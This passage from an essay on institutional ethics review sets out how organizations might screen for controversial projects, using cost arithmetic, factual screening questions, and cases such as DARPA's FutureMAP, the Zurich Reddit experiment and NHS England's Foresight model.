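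The monthly update would have helped Turner, whose proposal to Google DeepMind got lost among officials who had no deadline. But Google's Pentagon contract would probably not have qualified as a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon. Meta's rules on romantic talk with children would not have qualified either. The channel is also open only to employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team has no right to use it.

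A company could extend the same procedure to ethically explosive projects without waiting for a law. The deadline would have to be shorter than a quarter, which would have been far too slow for Turner. Directors would also need a warning they can't overlook. FutureMAP was one of sixteen programs in a long report, so each warning should be one page about one project. The page should describe what outsiders would object to in the words they would use, such as "the machine speaks in the voice of the dead husband", and require a dated decision.

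### A thousand projects

Suppose an organization has 1,000 projects, 10 of them ethically explosive. A short form flags 8 of the 10, along with 5% of the other 990, or about 50. The organization would then have to review about 58 projects, of which about one in seven would be ethically explosive.

If a full review takes 20 hours, reviewing all 58 flagged projects takes 1,160 hours, compared with 20,000 for reviewing every project. Most of those 1,160 hours go to the 50 false alarms. Suppose an experienced reader first spends an hour on each flagged project and clears 40 of the false alarms, but mistakenly clears one of the 8 explosive projects. The remaining 17 projects then take 340 hours to review in full. With the 58 hours of first reads, the total is 398 hours, a saving of 762.

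The organization could use some of the saving to make the form more sensitive. Suppose a broader form flags all 10 explosive projects and 20% of the rest, or 208 projects altogether. If the reader again clears four-fifths of the false alarms and one explosive project, 49 projects go to full review.

| Method | Projects flagged | Full reviews | Reviewers' hours | Explosive projects found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
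| Review everything | None | 1,000 | 20,000 | 10 |
| Short form, then full review | 58 | 58 | 1,160 | 8 |
| Short form, quick reading, then full review | 58 | 17 | 398 | 7 |
| Broader form, quick reading, then full review | 208 | 49 | 1,188 | 9 |

The broader form with a quick reading finds one more explosive project than the first form without it, for almost the same number of hours. Project teams would spend another 500 hours filling in either form, at half an hour per form. The table's figures hold only if a full review always recognizes an explosive project, which the Zurich and Meta cases make doubtful.

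The first form misses two explosive projects among the 942 it doesn't flag. The chance that any one of these 942 is explosive has fallen from 1 in 100 to 1 in 471, so leaders may reasonably feel safer. But the two missed projects now have official clearance, which gives their managers less reason to worry. Auditing a random tenth of the unflagged projects would take almost 1,900 hours and have only about a 19% chance of including at least one of the two. Warnings from staff are a better backup, because engineers see things that the manager who filled in the form left out.

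If only 2 of the 1,000 projects were explosive, the first form would still raise about 50 false alarms, and only about one flag in thirty would be real. Reviewers who see that many false alarms may stop taking any flag seriously. An organization should record how each flag turned out so it can drop questions that never help identify an explosive project.

### Questions that need no ethical training

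Almost every manager will answer yes to "Is this project ethical?" on a form. Managers can answer factual questions more reliably, and somebody else can check the answers. Five such questions would cover much of what has gone wrong in the cases so far.

| Question | FutureMAP | Zurich experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Will anyone believe something untrue because of the project? | No | Yes, that they were arguing with real people |
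| Could children take part or be affected? | No | Possibly, since Reddit accepts users from age 13 |
| Will the military, police or intelligence services use it? | Yes | No |
| Does the team plan to keep it secret from a partner or host? | No | Yes, from Reddit and the forum's moderators |
| Will it use personal data for a new purpose? | No | Yes, old posts to guess people's politics and ethnicity |

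The Zurich experiment would have triggered at least three of the five. The committee there already knew about the deception, so the form would have helped only if flagged projects also went to someone who could refuse them.

FutureMAP triggers only the military question, which is useless at DARPA because nearly every project there would trigger it. Asking whether members of the public will take part would have worked better, because the answer varies among DARPA's projects. That question is easy to choose in hindsight, though, and a different one may be needed to catch the next scandal. Each organization should at least drop the questions that all its projects trigger and ask about what would be unusual there.

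The wording of the screening questions matters too. The laboratory in the pill-reminder example might deny deceiving anyone, since it has told the patients that a machine is calling, but it could hardly deny using old voicemail messages for a new purpose. ADVISE would have triggered the intelligence and personal data questions on its first day.

### Asking people first

Flagging a reuse of personal data doesn't show whether anyone will mind. NHS England, which runs England's public health service, learned too late that the simplest way to find out is to ask the people affected or their representatives.

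In May 2025, researchers at University College London and King's College London announced Foresight, an AI model trained on the health records of about 57 million people in England to predict illness. The researchers worked inside NHS England's secure system, with names removed from the records. But NHS England had gathered the records for research on COVID-19, and many came from family doctors, who are legally responsible for what happens to their patients' data. A joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners said nobody had consulted it about using the records to train AI. NHS England paused the model in June.

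Nobody could have asked 57 million people individually, but a meeting with the two doctors' bodies would have taken an afternoon. Some patients could have attended too, since doctors don't always speak for them. The researchers could argue that the work had official approval and that the pause does harm because a model like this might one day prevent many illnesses. Those are good reasons to have held the meeting before the announcement, when NHS England could still have changed the plan or explained it calmly.

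If consulted, the doctors might have refused, or demanded something unrelated in return for agreeing. NHS England's leaders could then have decided whether to go ahead anyway, knowing what critics would say. Consultation suits projects like Foresight, which depend on people's cooperation. It would have been absurd for the Pentagon to ask the king of Jordan about a prediction market on his overthrow, but its staff could have predicted his reaction.

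### Objections to screening

Opponents of screening fear that staff will learn which answers avoid a review and that reviewers will stop reading the forms. In 2008 the chairman of the House homeland security committee complained of a growing backlog of DHS programs running without a privacy assessment, according to Nextgov's *DHS' annual privacy report later than expected, again* (2008). Biometric Update's *Is data privacy a priority for DHS* reported that the department's inspector general urged it in November 2020 to schedule regular reviews of old short forms. In January 2026, DHS's public list of its AI uses had all the required information but little about how well the immigration enforcement tools worked, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain*. Auditing a sample of "no" answers finds few missed projects directly, but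 it may make managers more careful if a false answer has consequences.

Delay is a more serious worry when work is urgent. In October 2026 a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force told Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, that it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". In the invented example, at least 95% of projects would wait only for a form and perhaps an hour's reading. DHS's long delays came partly from having too few reviewers. According to HSToday, immigration officials blamed limited resources and staff changes for their slow assessment of the phone-tracking devices. A deadline would help if a late review sent the decision to a senior leader instead of letting the project through. Under that rule, the Secret Service could still have put its operational needs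 first, but its director would have had to sign the decision.

Screening also creates documents that can leak, and journalists would want a page listing the worst things about a project. According to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, DHS fired a records officer after the short form for Mobile Fortify was released to 404 Media, and now labels signed forms "drafts" so that it can withhold them. The foundation campaigns against such secrecy and calls the firing illegal. Keeping an assessment confidential until it is finished is reasonable. But a leaked assessment would do far more harm if leaders had read it and changed nothing, whereas it would be evidence in their favor if they had changed the project.

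Some leaders would rather not be told about a controversial project, and some subordinates willingly keep it from them. John Poindexter, who later ran the office behind FutureMAP, told Congress in 1987 that he had not asked President Reagan about diverting money from Iranian arms sales to Nicaraguan rebels because he wanted to "provide some future deniability for the President". There is no evidence that anyone kept FutureMAP from Wolfowitz for that reason, but a leader who has to deny knowing about a project may prefer that the denial be true.

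In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, shareholders can sue directors who make no good-faith effort to set up a system for hearing about serious problems. In 2019 the state's supreme court let such a suit go ahead against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board appeared to have had no system for monitoring food safety. By contrast, directors who receive a warning and then make a bad decision face little legal risk.

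Government officials and university presidents face no such suits, so their organizations would have to write the duty into their own rules. Reviewers could record when they sent each warning and who received it. An official who wanted to avoid the warnings would then have to ask the reviewers in writing to stop sending them.
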